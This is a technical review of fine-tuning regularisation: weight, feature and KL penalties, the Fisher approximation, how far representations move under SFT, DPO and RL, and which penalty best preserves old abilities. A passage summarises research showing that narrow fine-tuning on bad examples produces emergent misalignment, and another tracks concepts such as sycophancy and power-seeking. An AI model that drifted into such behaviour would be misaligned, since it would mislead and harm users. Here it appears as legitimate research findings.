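For real layers the bound is worse, because a weight matrix can stretch some directions much more than others. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem for plain feedforward networks multiplies the bound by κ² for every layer, where κ is the largest ratio between the most and least stretched directions. The nonlinearity adds a further factor. With κ = 10 and sixteen layers, the κ² factors alone multiply the bound by 10³².

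They also tested whether depth matters this much in practice. They trained perceptrons with 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits, then moved every layer along its gradient by a set fraction of that layer's size. The 16-layer network's loss grew almost exponentially with the fraction, while the 2-layer network degraded much more mildly. L2-SP grows only with the square of the weight change, so in a deep network the penalty can rise far more slowly than the loss. L2-SP also doesn't account for the size of the weights being changed. In the toy network, moving v from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 10% and moving w from 2 to 2.1 changes it by 5%, but the penalty is the same for both.

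*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) has a bound in absolute terms. Suppose all parameters lie between −1 and 1, all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and no parameter moves by more than Δ. Then the output of a network with L hidden layers moves by at most

Δ · (L + 1) · (p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1)···(p_L + 1)

where p₀ is the number of inputs and the other p's are the widths of the hidden layers. With 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, this comes to about 416 million times Δ. A change of one millionth in every weight could therefore move the output by up to 416. Features have bounds of the same kind, since a hidden layer is the output of a shorter network.

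Such bounds are also loose for transformers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) caps how much a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. The cap also limits the effect of weight changes, because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers. With a cap of 10, a 145-million-parameter transformer reached 21% accuracy on web text, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The trained network stayed far from that worst case, with a largest activation of only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. A weight penalty may therefore hold features and outputs in place quite well, but this has to be measured because the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

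### Features, outputs and the head between them

Suppose fine-tuning changes the final features from h to h′ and the head from v to v′. The output then changes by

v′·h′ − v·h = v′·(h′ − h) + (v′ − v)·h

A feature penalty makes h′ − h small but doesn't constrain v′ − v, which is why the toy network could reverse its answers without incurring any penalty. If the engineer freezes the head, the term containing v′ − v disappears and the output can change by at most ‖v‖·‖h′ − h‖.

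With a frozen head, a feature penalty also limits KL divergence on the anchor inputs. If no logit moves by more than ε, the log of the softmax's normalising term also moves by at most ε, so no log-probability moves by more than 2ε. KL divergence is an average of changes in log-probability, so it is at most 2ε in either direction. For example, if each row of the head has length 2 and the features move by 0.05, no logit moves by more than 0.1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.2 nats.

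Normalising the features before comparing them, as LDIFS does, weakens the link between close features and close outputs. In the toy network, doubling w while leaving v alone doubles the output but doesn't change h divided by its length. Many transformers rescale the last activations before the head, so doubling those activations doesn't change the output either.

Conversely, matching the outputs does not bound the features, because the head can cancel changes in the layers below it, as v did in the toy network. In a classifier with ten classes and 768 features, at least 758 independent feature directions also have no effect on any logit, so the features can move along them without limit. Freezing the head helps here too. A language model's head usually has many more rows than there are features, so if it is frozen and the logits match exactly, the final features normally have to match as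 well. Features in earlier layers can still differ, and when the outputs match only approximately, a small KL divergence limits the features only under further assumptions.

Matching features or outputs does not keep the weights close. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017) point out in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* that permuting the neurons in a layer or rescaling one layer against another changes the weights without changing the function. A large distance in weight space therefore does not prove that anything else has changed.

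Rannen Triki and colleagues also prove that computing a function's norm, a measure of its size, from the network's weights is NP-hard in general. They show how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a four-layer ReLU network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Computing the network's norm would therefore settle whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. The norm is the distance to a network that always outputs zero, so computing the distance between two networks is at least as hard. In practice, people estimate these quantities by averaging over sampled inputs, as feature and output penalties do with their anchor inputs.

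### The Fisher approximation to KL

For very small weight changes, the link between weights and output probabilities has a simple form. Take one input, and write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of output y and p(y) for the probability after the weights have moved by δ. The forward KL is

Σ_y p₀(y) · [log p₀(y) − log p(y)]

Now expand log p(y) around the starting weights, where g_y is its gradient and H_y its matrix of second derivatives:

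log p(y) ≈ log p₀(y) + g_y·δ + ½ δᵀH_yδ

Substituting this gives

KL ≈ −E[g_y]·δ − ½ δᵀE[H_y]δ

where E averages over outputs that the starting model would produce. The gradient of a logarithm is g_y = ∇p(y)/p₀(y), so its average is Σ_y ∇p(y), the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so this is zero. Differentiating the logarithm again gives H_y = ∇²p(y)/p₀(y) − g_y g_yᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves

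KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E[g_y g_yᵀ]

F averaged over inputs is the Fisher matrix, and EWC uses its diagonal. Forward and reverse KL agree up to second order. *Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale* (2023) adds that this approximation doesn't require the starting model to be at a minimum of its own loss. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero at δ = 0, so its gradient is zero there.

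We can apply this to the toy network by treating its output as the logit of a yes-or-no classifier. At x = 1 the logit is 2, so the probability of "yes" is 0.88. The approximation is then 0.0525 · (δw + 2δv)², and keeping only the diagonal of F gives 0.0525 · (δw² + 4δv²).

| New weights | Exact KL | Full Fisher | Diagonal Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2.2, v = 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| w = 2.2, v = 1/1.1 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0038 |
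| w = 4, v = 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| w = 2, v = −1 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The full and diagonal versions are both accurate for a small change to w alone. When v shrinks to compensate, the off-diagonal entries of F almost cancel the penalty, as they should, but the diagonal version penalizes both changes. EWC would therefore resist a rescaling that leaves every output unchanged. For large changes even the full matrix is inaccurate. In this example, it penalizes the harmless rescaling and underestimates the effect of the reversal by almost half.

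The formula needs log-probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) states the limit only for "sufficiently regular parametrisations," but ReLU networks have kinks. People also often substitute the label-based empirical Fisher because it needs fewer backward passes. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) makes this substitution and notes that the equality with the second derivatives then no longer holds. With the empirical Fisher, the equality holds only when the model's probabilities match those of the data.

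On a language model, the diagonal Fisher prediction of the rise in loss can be far too low. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B. Rounding a weight to 4 bits leaves an interval in which it can move without changing its stored code, and the paper added random noise within these intervals. The rise in loss on Wikipedia text was 196 times larger than predicted when the noise spanned a quarter of each interval, and 383 times larger when it spanned the whole interval.

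The missing off-diagonal entries can't account for this gap, since they cancel on average when the changes to different weights are random and independent. Liu and colleagues are left with two explanations that their data don't distinguish between. The first is the total size of the change, since each weight moved only slightly but 1.4 billion moved at once. The loss grew with about the 2.4th power of the noise instead of its square, which supports this explanation. The second is an estimation error. They squared the gradient after averaging it over chunks of 1,024 tokens, and averaging first cancels much of what the square should capture. That could shrink the estimate by a factor of around a thousand, which is about the size of the gap. Anyone who computes a Fisher matrix from batch gradients risks the same error.

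Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show that even a very accurate local approximation may not predict forgetting. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with low-rank adapters. For 64 facts in each model, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. They built a linear model of how each margin responds by nudging the weights in eight directions. It predicted the effect of new nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest they had checked the linear model on. They also prove that even exact measurements inside a neighbourhood cannot determine what happens outside it.

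Su and Zhang still used the linear model to derive an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin falls to nearly zero during training. The limit includes an allowance for how much the response itself changes during training. It held in all 112 conditions, whereas a simpler version without the allowance failed in 14. However, the full version covers only facts whose margin is larger than the allowance. These results are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

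Penalizing distance from the starting weights should make local approximations more reliable, because it keeps the model in the region where they apply. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes a penalty toward the pretrained weights and bounds both how far the weights move and how far the outputs can differ from those of the linear approximation.

### Weight distance and function distance during training

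Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, asked how the two distances relate along the paths that training really takes. They define the function-space distance between networks f and g by

d(f, g)² = average over inputs x of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

where the outputs are probabilities after the softmax. A few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate it to within a few percent.

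They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared weight distance with function distance at three scales. Measured from the random starting point, function distance rose with weight distance, but the slope changed during training. Between one epoch (a full pass over the data) and the next, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so the epochs that moved the weights furthest tended to change the function less. Between single updates, the two distances were more strongly correlated late in training than early on, when the network was learning fastest.

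A given weight change altered the function most in the early epochs. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell and settled around the time the test error stopped improving, even though the network was still changing. Removing batch normalisation and weight decay changed some of the trends, but the ratio still varied considerably over training. In another test, three networks with different random initial weights began with almost the same function and at first followed nearly the same path through function space, while their weights moved further and further apart.

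These networks were trained from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained network. The steadier ratio seen late in training may therefore be the better guide to a short fine-tuning run on similar data. A very different task or a new head might bring back the early pattern.

Benjamin and colleagues also used function distance as an output penalty. A network learned eight versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and the penalty discouraged changes in its outputs on 1,024 stored examples from earlier versions. This preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or simply retraining on the same examples, but no better than synaptic intelligence, another weighted penalty on weight changes. The stored examples took slightly less space than EWC's extra numbers, which were equal in count to the pixels in 1,465 images.

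### Newer measurements on larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a large language model, but several teams have measured parts of it. *LLM DNA* (2025) represents a model's behaviour as a vector and measures how far that vector moves when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on 10 problems moved it by 0.69, and on 10,000 problems by 0.80. This resembles the quick early movement in function space that Benjamin and colleagues saw, though *LLM DNA* compares movement with the amount of data rather than with weight distance.

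*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) updated a pretrained CLIP model along ten random directions in each of several spaces and tested its out-of-distribution robustness. Distance in weights, features or logits was an imperfect proxy for the paper's own function-space distance, which tracked robustness reasonably well. Updates in weight, feature or logit space did not always give satisfactory robustness.

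Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the distances most directly in *RL's Razor*. They pretrained a three-layer network on two tasks, telling odd digits from even ones and recognising items of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone, using supervised learning or RL with many settings, and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve in each distance explains.

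| Distance from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Some networks moved far in weight space without forgetting, and others forgot after a small move. L2 distance between output probabilities, which is close to what Benjamin and colleagues used, predicted forgetting no better than distance in weights or activations. The Fisher-weighted distance is a second-order estimate of KL on the old task's inputs, so its modest score suggests that these networks had moved too far for the approximation to hold, or that the Fisher estimate was poor.

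Forward KL's success is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on the digits, while the forgetting was on clothing. Closeness in KL on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee closeness on another, as the toy network's second input shows. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain the result. Their ranking of distances also comes only from the small network used for the digits and clothing. With Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model, KL on the new task still predicted forgetting, but R² fell to 0.71.

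*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) checked the same relation on two larger models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on the KUP dataset, a larger KL on the training data was moderately correlated with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics. After training on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six data points, which is too few to overturn the earlier result but enough to doubt that a small KL on the training inputs reliably preserves behaviour on other inputs.

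## How far do internal representations actually move when language models are fine-tuned?

Most measurements on language models find that fine-tuning leaves much of the starting model's internal structure in place, even though a model could in theory keep its outputs while its features change completely. The KL penalty alone doesn't explain this, since some of the clearest examples come from models trained without one.

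A linear probe may still be able to read a concept from a model's activations after fine-tuning for several reasons. The penalty may have protected the concept because the model needed it to keep its old answers. The task may have produced no gradient that would change the concept. Or the training steps may have been too few and too small to reorganise a large network, even if the gradient favoured doing so.

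These explanations predict different results. If the penalty preserved the concept, the concept should disappear when an engineer sets β to zero and trains to the same reward. If there was no gradient against the concept, it should survive without the penalty, even at a higher learning rate. If the concept survived because the steps were small, a higher learning rate or a longer run should damage it.

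### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning normally has no KL term, so it shows how far features move without one. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare four fine-tuned language models with their pretrained versions, layer by layer. For every model and task, the largest changes were in the later layers.

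The amount of change also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compares networks before and after low-rank updates on small classification tasks. On two paraphrase tasks, which involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, CKA in the final layer stayed high even when the rank of the update rose from 1 to 7. On sentiment and grammar tasks, CKA fell as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers. The paper attributes the high CKA on the paraphrase tasks to their needing only modest adjustments to the pretrained features.

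Fine-tuning on a narrow training set can move features on unrelated inputs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice or insecure code. They used low-rank adapters and a cross-entropy loss with no KL penalty. They measured how the activations on each prompt shifted, excluding the responses, and reconstructed the shifts on general questions from the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts. At the last prompt token, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts.

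For comparison, 128 random directions in a space of 5,120 features would give a cosine similarity of about √(128/5120) ≈ 0.16. That baseline is easy to exceed, because a few large coordinates often dominate any change in a transformer's activations. Cosine similarity also measures only the direction of a shift. Still, fine-tuning on financial advice evidently moved the activations for unrelated questions in much the same directions.

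The prompts whose representations overlapped most with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted most like them. In the middle of the network, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer it explained only 26%. This resembles the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, in which an input's features move according to its overlap with the training data. One therefore can't assume that fine-tuning leaves a concept's representation unchanged because the examples never mention it.

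### Preference optimisation

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of a model that produce toxic text, then checked what preference training had done to them. They used GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model. Each of its layers contains a feed-forward block of 4,096 units, and unit i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. If x is the activation vector that enters the block, the block adds

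Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

to it, where σ is a nonlinear function that is close to zero when its input is negative. The key determines when a unit fires, and the value vector makes certain words more or less likely.

The researchers trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of the top ones promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on an automated scale.

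They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors, like all the model's other parameters, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their starting values. Many small weight changes together shifted the activations by a consistent offset, away from the region where the toxic units fire. When the team multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten, the toxicity score rose again to 0.458.

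DPO's loss compares the current model with the reference policy instead of adding a separate KL term, and here β was 0.1. Lee and colleagues conjecture that this implicit KL regularisation explains why the changes were small and widely spread. They contrast their result with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks without KL regularisation added "wrappers" in the late layers. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL regularisation.

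The training settings alone could explain the small changes. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs in batches of four, or roughly 1,500 updates. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and the optimizer, RMSprop, rescales gradients much as Adam does, so a typical update moves a weight by about 10⁻⁶. Even if every update pushed in the same direction, the weight would move only about 0.0015 in total. The toxic vectors might therefore have changed just as little with a much weaker KL constraint. The absence of a gradient is a less likely explanation, since shrinking those vectors would have lowered the loss by making toxic continuations less probable.

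### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

RL usually changes a model's features less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task, so the RL models hadn't simply learned less of it. They measured how similar each model's features were to the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using CKNNA, a version of CKA based on nearest neighbours. The similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

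*PRISM* (2026) reports even smaller changes from RL. It compares three language models before and after RL on encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems, and finds linear CKA above 0.998 throughout. Mid-training, an extra stage of training before RL, had a much larger effect. In the last layer of one model, it lowered CKA to about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on the other texts.

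A CKA near 1 doesn't rule out important changes during RL, although *PRISM* attributes all the representational change to mid-training. CKA centres each feature on zero before comparing the models, so adding the same offset to every input's activations leaves the score at exactly 1. The shift that Lee and colleagues found after DPO was largely of this kind, and it halved the model's toxicity. *PRISM* also averages activations over each text, which can hide changes at individual tokens.

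Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used a measure that does detect such offsets. For each layer, they projected the activations onto two principal components and took the mean, then averaged these means over the layers. The distance between two models' averages is the "PCA shift." They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with RL that rewarded correct answers or by imitating solutions that a larger model wrote with or without extended reasoning.

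| Training | Shift: math | Shift: other reasoning | Shift: non-reasoning | Non-reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.7% |
| Supervised, without extended reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| Supervised, with extended reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

RL produced the smallest shift in every column. Outputs after RL also stayed closer to the starting model's. Their KL divergence on instruction-following prompts was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for supervised training without extended reasoning. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the structure that general abilities depend on.

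The non-reasoning results don't support that conclusion well. Supervised training with extended reasoning moved the features about as far as RL did, yet accuracy fell by 24.6 points after the supervised training and rose by 7.5 after RL. The supervised model whose features moved farthest also scored higher than the one whose features moved less. The distance between average features is evidently a poor guide to what a model can still do.

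A KL penalty can't explain the small shifts after RL, because Huan and colleagues set its coefficient to zero. The learning rates are a more likely cause: 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training and 10⁻⁶ for RL. The reported batch sizes imply about 140 updates for supervised training and 560 for RL. If the optimizer was similar to Adam, supervised training could move each weight up to about twelve times as far. The gradients also differ, since RL reinforces text that the model already writes, while supervised training uses another model's text. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning rates.

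### Changing the strength of the penalty

Researchers have to vary β to find out what the KL penalty itself contributes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for supervised fine-tuning in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics and programming problems, adding a reverse KL penalty with β at 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. They measured changes in behaviour unrelated to those tasks, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting flattery. The average change fell from 4.7 percentage points without a penalty to 4.3, 3.8 and 2.3 as β increased.

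They also examined how the models represent seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they collected examples of opposite behaviours and computed the distance between the two groups' average activations. They divided this by the same distance in the starting model, so a ratio of 1 means the distance did not change. After mathematics training, the ratio for refusal in Qwen2.5-3B was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and rose to 0.92 with a stronger penalty.

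These results suggest that an output penalty can also affect internal representations, though the improvement is modest. A probe may still separate two groups that have moved closer together, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. The groups could also have rotated while staying the same distance apart, which would leave the ratio at 1 even though the representations had changed. Since a larger β holds back training, some of the recovery may come from the model having changed less overall.

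Elcock and colleagues also trained models with GRPO, a form of RL that they describe as KL-anchored. Averaged over four starting models, behaviour changed by 1.5 points after GRPO and 5.0 after plain supervised fine-tuning. Concept distances also stayed closer to their starting values with GRPO. During supervised training, some behaviours got worse and later partly recovered, but the representations kept moving away from the starting model. So recovered behaviour is not enough to show that the original features have returned.

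In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment that varied β in RL itself. They pretrained small transformers on artificial sequences produced by two hidden variables, and the models learned to track the probabilities of both. RL then rewarded the models for choosing a token from the right class, which depended on only one of the variables. The other variable affected which token the pretrained model preferred within each class, but it had no effect on the reward.

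The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded tokens. The model must therefore keep using the variable that doesn't affect the reward, however small the penalty coefficient β is. Without a penalty, any split of probability between those tokens earns the same reward.

The researchers measured whether a newly fitted probe could read the ignored variable, whether changing the variable still affected the model's decisions, and how much of the activation variance the variable accounted for. They split the readable information into a part that helps predict the next token and a part that matters only for later tokens. The values below are relative to the pretrained model, where each is 1.

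| Training | Readable: next token | Readable: later tokens | Effect on decisions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| RL, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 |
| RL or DPO, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL, β = 0 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |

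Most of the information survived even without a penalty, but its effect on the model's decisions depended strongly on β. Of the 172 runs in which the information's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value, 153 still kept at least 90% of the readable information.

Li and colleagues also compared runs, with and without a penalty, in which the outputs had moved equally far from the starting model. A probe could read the later-token information about equally well in both, scoring 0.82 to 0.94 with the penalty and 0.86 to 0.87 without. But without the penalty, the model had already started to lose its original preferences within each class. In this experiment, whether the information remained readable depended mainly on how far the model had moved, while the penalty determined whether the model kept using it.

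Information could survive and still be hard to use for a new task. Li and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new linear output layer on a task that needed the ignored variable. This took 154 to 244 training steps on the pretrained model and 233 to 432 after RL with a penalty. After RL without a penalty, it took at least 943 steps and sometimes more than 2,000. After supervised training, it was never complete within 2,000 steps.

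Even with the penalty at β = 0.04, the directions that represented the ignored variable rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. Probes fitted to the starting model failed, but new probes could recover the information almost as well as before. Someone who reused an old probe would wrongly conclude that training had erased the information. A feature penalty like LDIFS would have penalized this rotation directly.

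Features that survive fine-tuning without a penalty may also disappear with more training. In a stress test, Li and colleagues combined supervised training with very strong weight decay. The readable information about later tokens fell to 0.69 of its original level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. Weight decay can remove a feature that doesn't help reduce the loss, even when no gradient pushes against it. With RL at β = 0.04 and the same weight decay, 0.64 of the information remained at the end, even though the optimal policy didn't depend on it.

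A repeat of the main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, which had to infer the hidden variables from a sequence of letters in the prompt. Training used low-rank adapters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In every run, including those without a penalty, probes could read the ignored variable as well after training as before. But without the penalty, the model's preferences between equally rewarded letters became ten to twenty times stronger, measured in log-odds. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.3 or above, these preferences returned to about their original strength within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, they first grew six- to ninefold, and in the one run that continued, they took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return.

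The unpenalised RL runs moved away from the closest optimal policy. Most of the small transformers collapsed onto one token per class, and training exaggerated the Qwen models' existing preferences. This is evidence against the argument, which Li and colleagues attribute to Shenfeld and colleagues, that policy-gradient RL selects the closest optimal policy even without a KL term. The internal information survived in both cases, so low representational drift doesn't guarantee that behaviour is preserved.

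### Matching outputs from a different starting point

In all the experiments so far, the fine-tuned model started with the same features as its reference. *OWLET* (2026) describes a different case, in which a video language model is trained to match the outputs of a fixed teacher. Training on the output KL alone reduced it to 0.046, but the average of 1 − CKA across layers remained at 0.386. The two models gave similar predictions, but their internal representations of the same examples were quite different.

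This supports the theoretical point that matching outputs doesn't force features to match. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, where the features match at the start. But if other training has already changed a model's features, an output penalty may restore the old answers without restoring the old features.

### An experiment on natural tasks

Nobody seems to have varied β alone during RL on a natural language task while measuring how much the hidden states change. Li and colleagues ran this experiment only on artificial sequences, and they note that the size of the effect on natural tasks has not been measured. Elcock and colleagues used natural tasks, but varied β only in supervised fine-tuning.

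An experiment to fill this gap would start every run from the same model, use the same prompts, reward, optimizer and number of updates, and vary β across values such as 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.3. Several random seeds at each setting would show how much runs differ by chance. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let researchers compare models at equal reward, at equal distance from the starting weights, and after equal numbers of updates.

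Researchers could apply the original probes and fit new ones at each checkpoint of RL fine-tuning, to distinguish concepts the model has lost from those it has re-encoded. They could measure raw feature distance as well as CKA, because CKA ignores uniform offsets, on both the RL prompts and unrelated text. They could also change a concept's representation and observe the model's response, to test whether the model still uses it.

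They would also need to repeat the runs at several learning rates. If concepts survive at β = 0 with a low learning rate but disappear with a high one, the small steps preserved them. If they survive at both, learning the task probably required little change to them. If models trained with a larger β retain concepts that unpenalised models lose at the same reward and the same distance from the starting weights, that would be evidence that the penalty preserves them.

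## Which penalty best protects abilities the model already had?

No penalty has protected old abilities best in every experiment. Almost any penalty will protect them if it is strong enough to stop the model learning, so a comparison also has to include performance on the new task. In Sanyal and colleagues' Llama experiment, averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights kept slightly more programming ability than the L2 penalty did, but lost much more of the gain in mathematics. A different averaging ratio or penalty coefficient would have given different scores.

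Researchers deal with this by training at several penalty strengths and plotting old-task performance against new-task performance. The best points for each method form its trade-off curve, or Pareto front. One method is clearly better than another if it retains more old-task performance at every level of new-task performance.

### The alignment tax

RLHF can lower a language model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, a loss called the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared ways to reduce it on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model that they had first trained to follow instructions. Their main RLHF method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and they trained the model on those responses. As the reward rose, reading comprehension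 and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

| Remedy | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty toward the starting weights | five coefficients from 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty toward the starting weights | five coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Low-rank adapters | several ranks from 16 to 512 |
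| Distillation (squared difference between output probabilities) | 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Weight averaging after training | ratios from 0 to 1 |

For the remedies that change the training itself, Lin and colleagues collected the winning responses from a completed run and trained the starting model on that fixed collection. All the remedies reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Weight averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others. Lin and colleagues don't rank the rest, so their experiment doesn't settle whether a weight penalty beats distillation. The distillation coefficients are also a hundredfold apart, which leaves large gaps in distillation's curve. Averaging's curve is easier to fill in, because a single RLHF run supplies every point on it, while a penalty needs a new run for each coefficient.

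They tested the KL penalty separately, using the RL algorithm PPO and coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging was much more effective. With coefficients below 0.05, training collapsed before reaching the highest reward, and models suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. So the PPO models they averaged presumably had a KL penalty too, and averaging may work best as an addition to the penalty.

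Another remedy, replay, mixes pretraining text into RLHF. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on the other two sets of benchmarks. The replayed text was still a tiny fraction of the pretraining corpus, so it may have covered some abilities poorly.

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues use a simplified model in which each network relies on n features and each feature fails with probability p. A single network's accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n. If two networks for similar tasks share m of their features, the accuracy of their average rises with

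(1 − p) · √2 · n/√(n + m)

With n = 100, the factor after (1 − p) is 10 for a single network, 11.5 for an average of two networks that share half their features, and 14.1 for an average of two that share none. The factor is larger with fewer shared features because different features are less likely to fail together. But a network still has most of its starting features just after RLHF. If m is close to n, the formula predicts almost no gain, so the explanation depends on RLHF having changed the features considerably.

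The theory also suggests averaging the early layers, where different tasks are more likely to use similar features. When the team averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then chose a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. A penalty could also vary by layer, but their comparison used one coefficient for the whole network.

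### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. Their main experiments compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as the new tasks. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They rewarded success in the RL runs and used no KL penalty.

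For each method, they trained dozens of language models with different settings and plotted new-task accuracy against forgetting. At the same new-task accuracy, models trained with RL forgot much less than those trained with supervision, and the gap was widest in mathematics. The learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training. This comparison is fairer than the one by Huan and colleagues, who used a supervised learning rate fifty times the RL one. Supervised training showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

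The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL on the new task, with an R² of 0.96 in the small network trained on digits and clothing and 0.71 in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in language models to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. In the small network, distances in weights and activations predicted forgetting much less well. RL and supervised training fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL, but on different curves when it was plotted against the shift in activations, so the same shift went with different amounts of forgetting.

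They also checked a claim that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. In their runs, that sparsity came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to record very small updates. Training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance without the sparsity.

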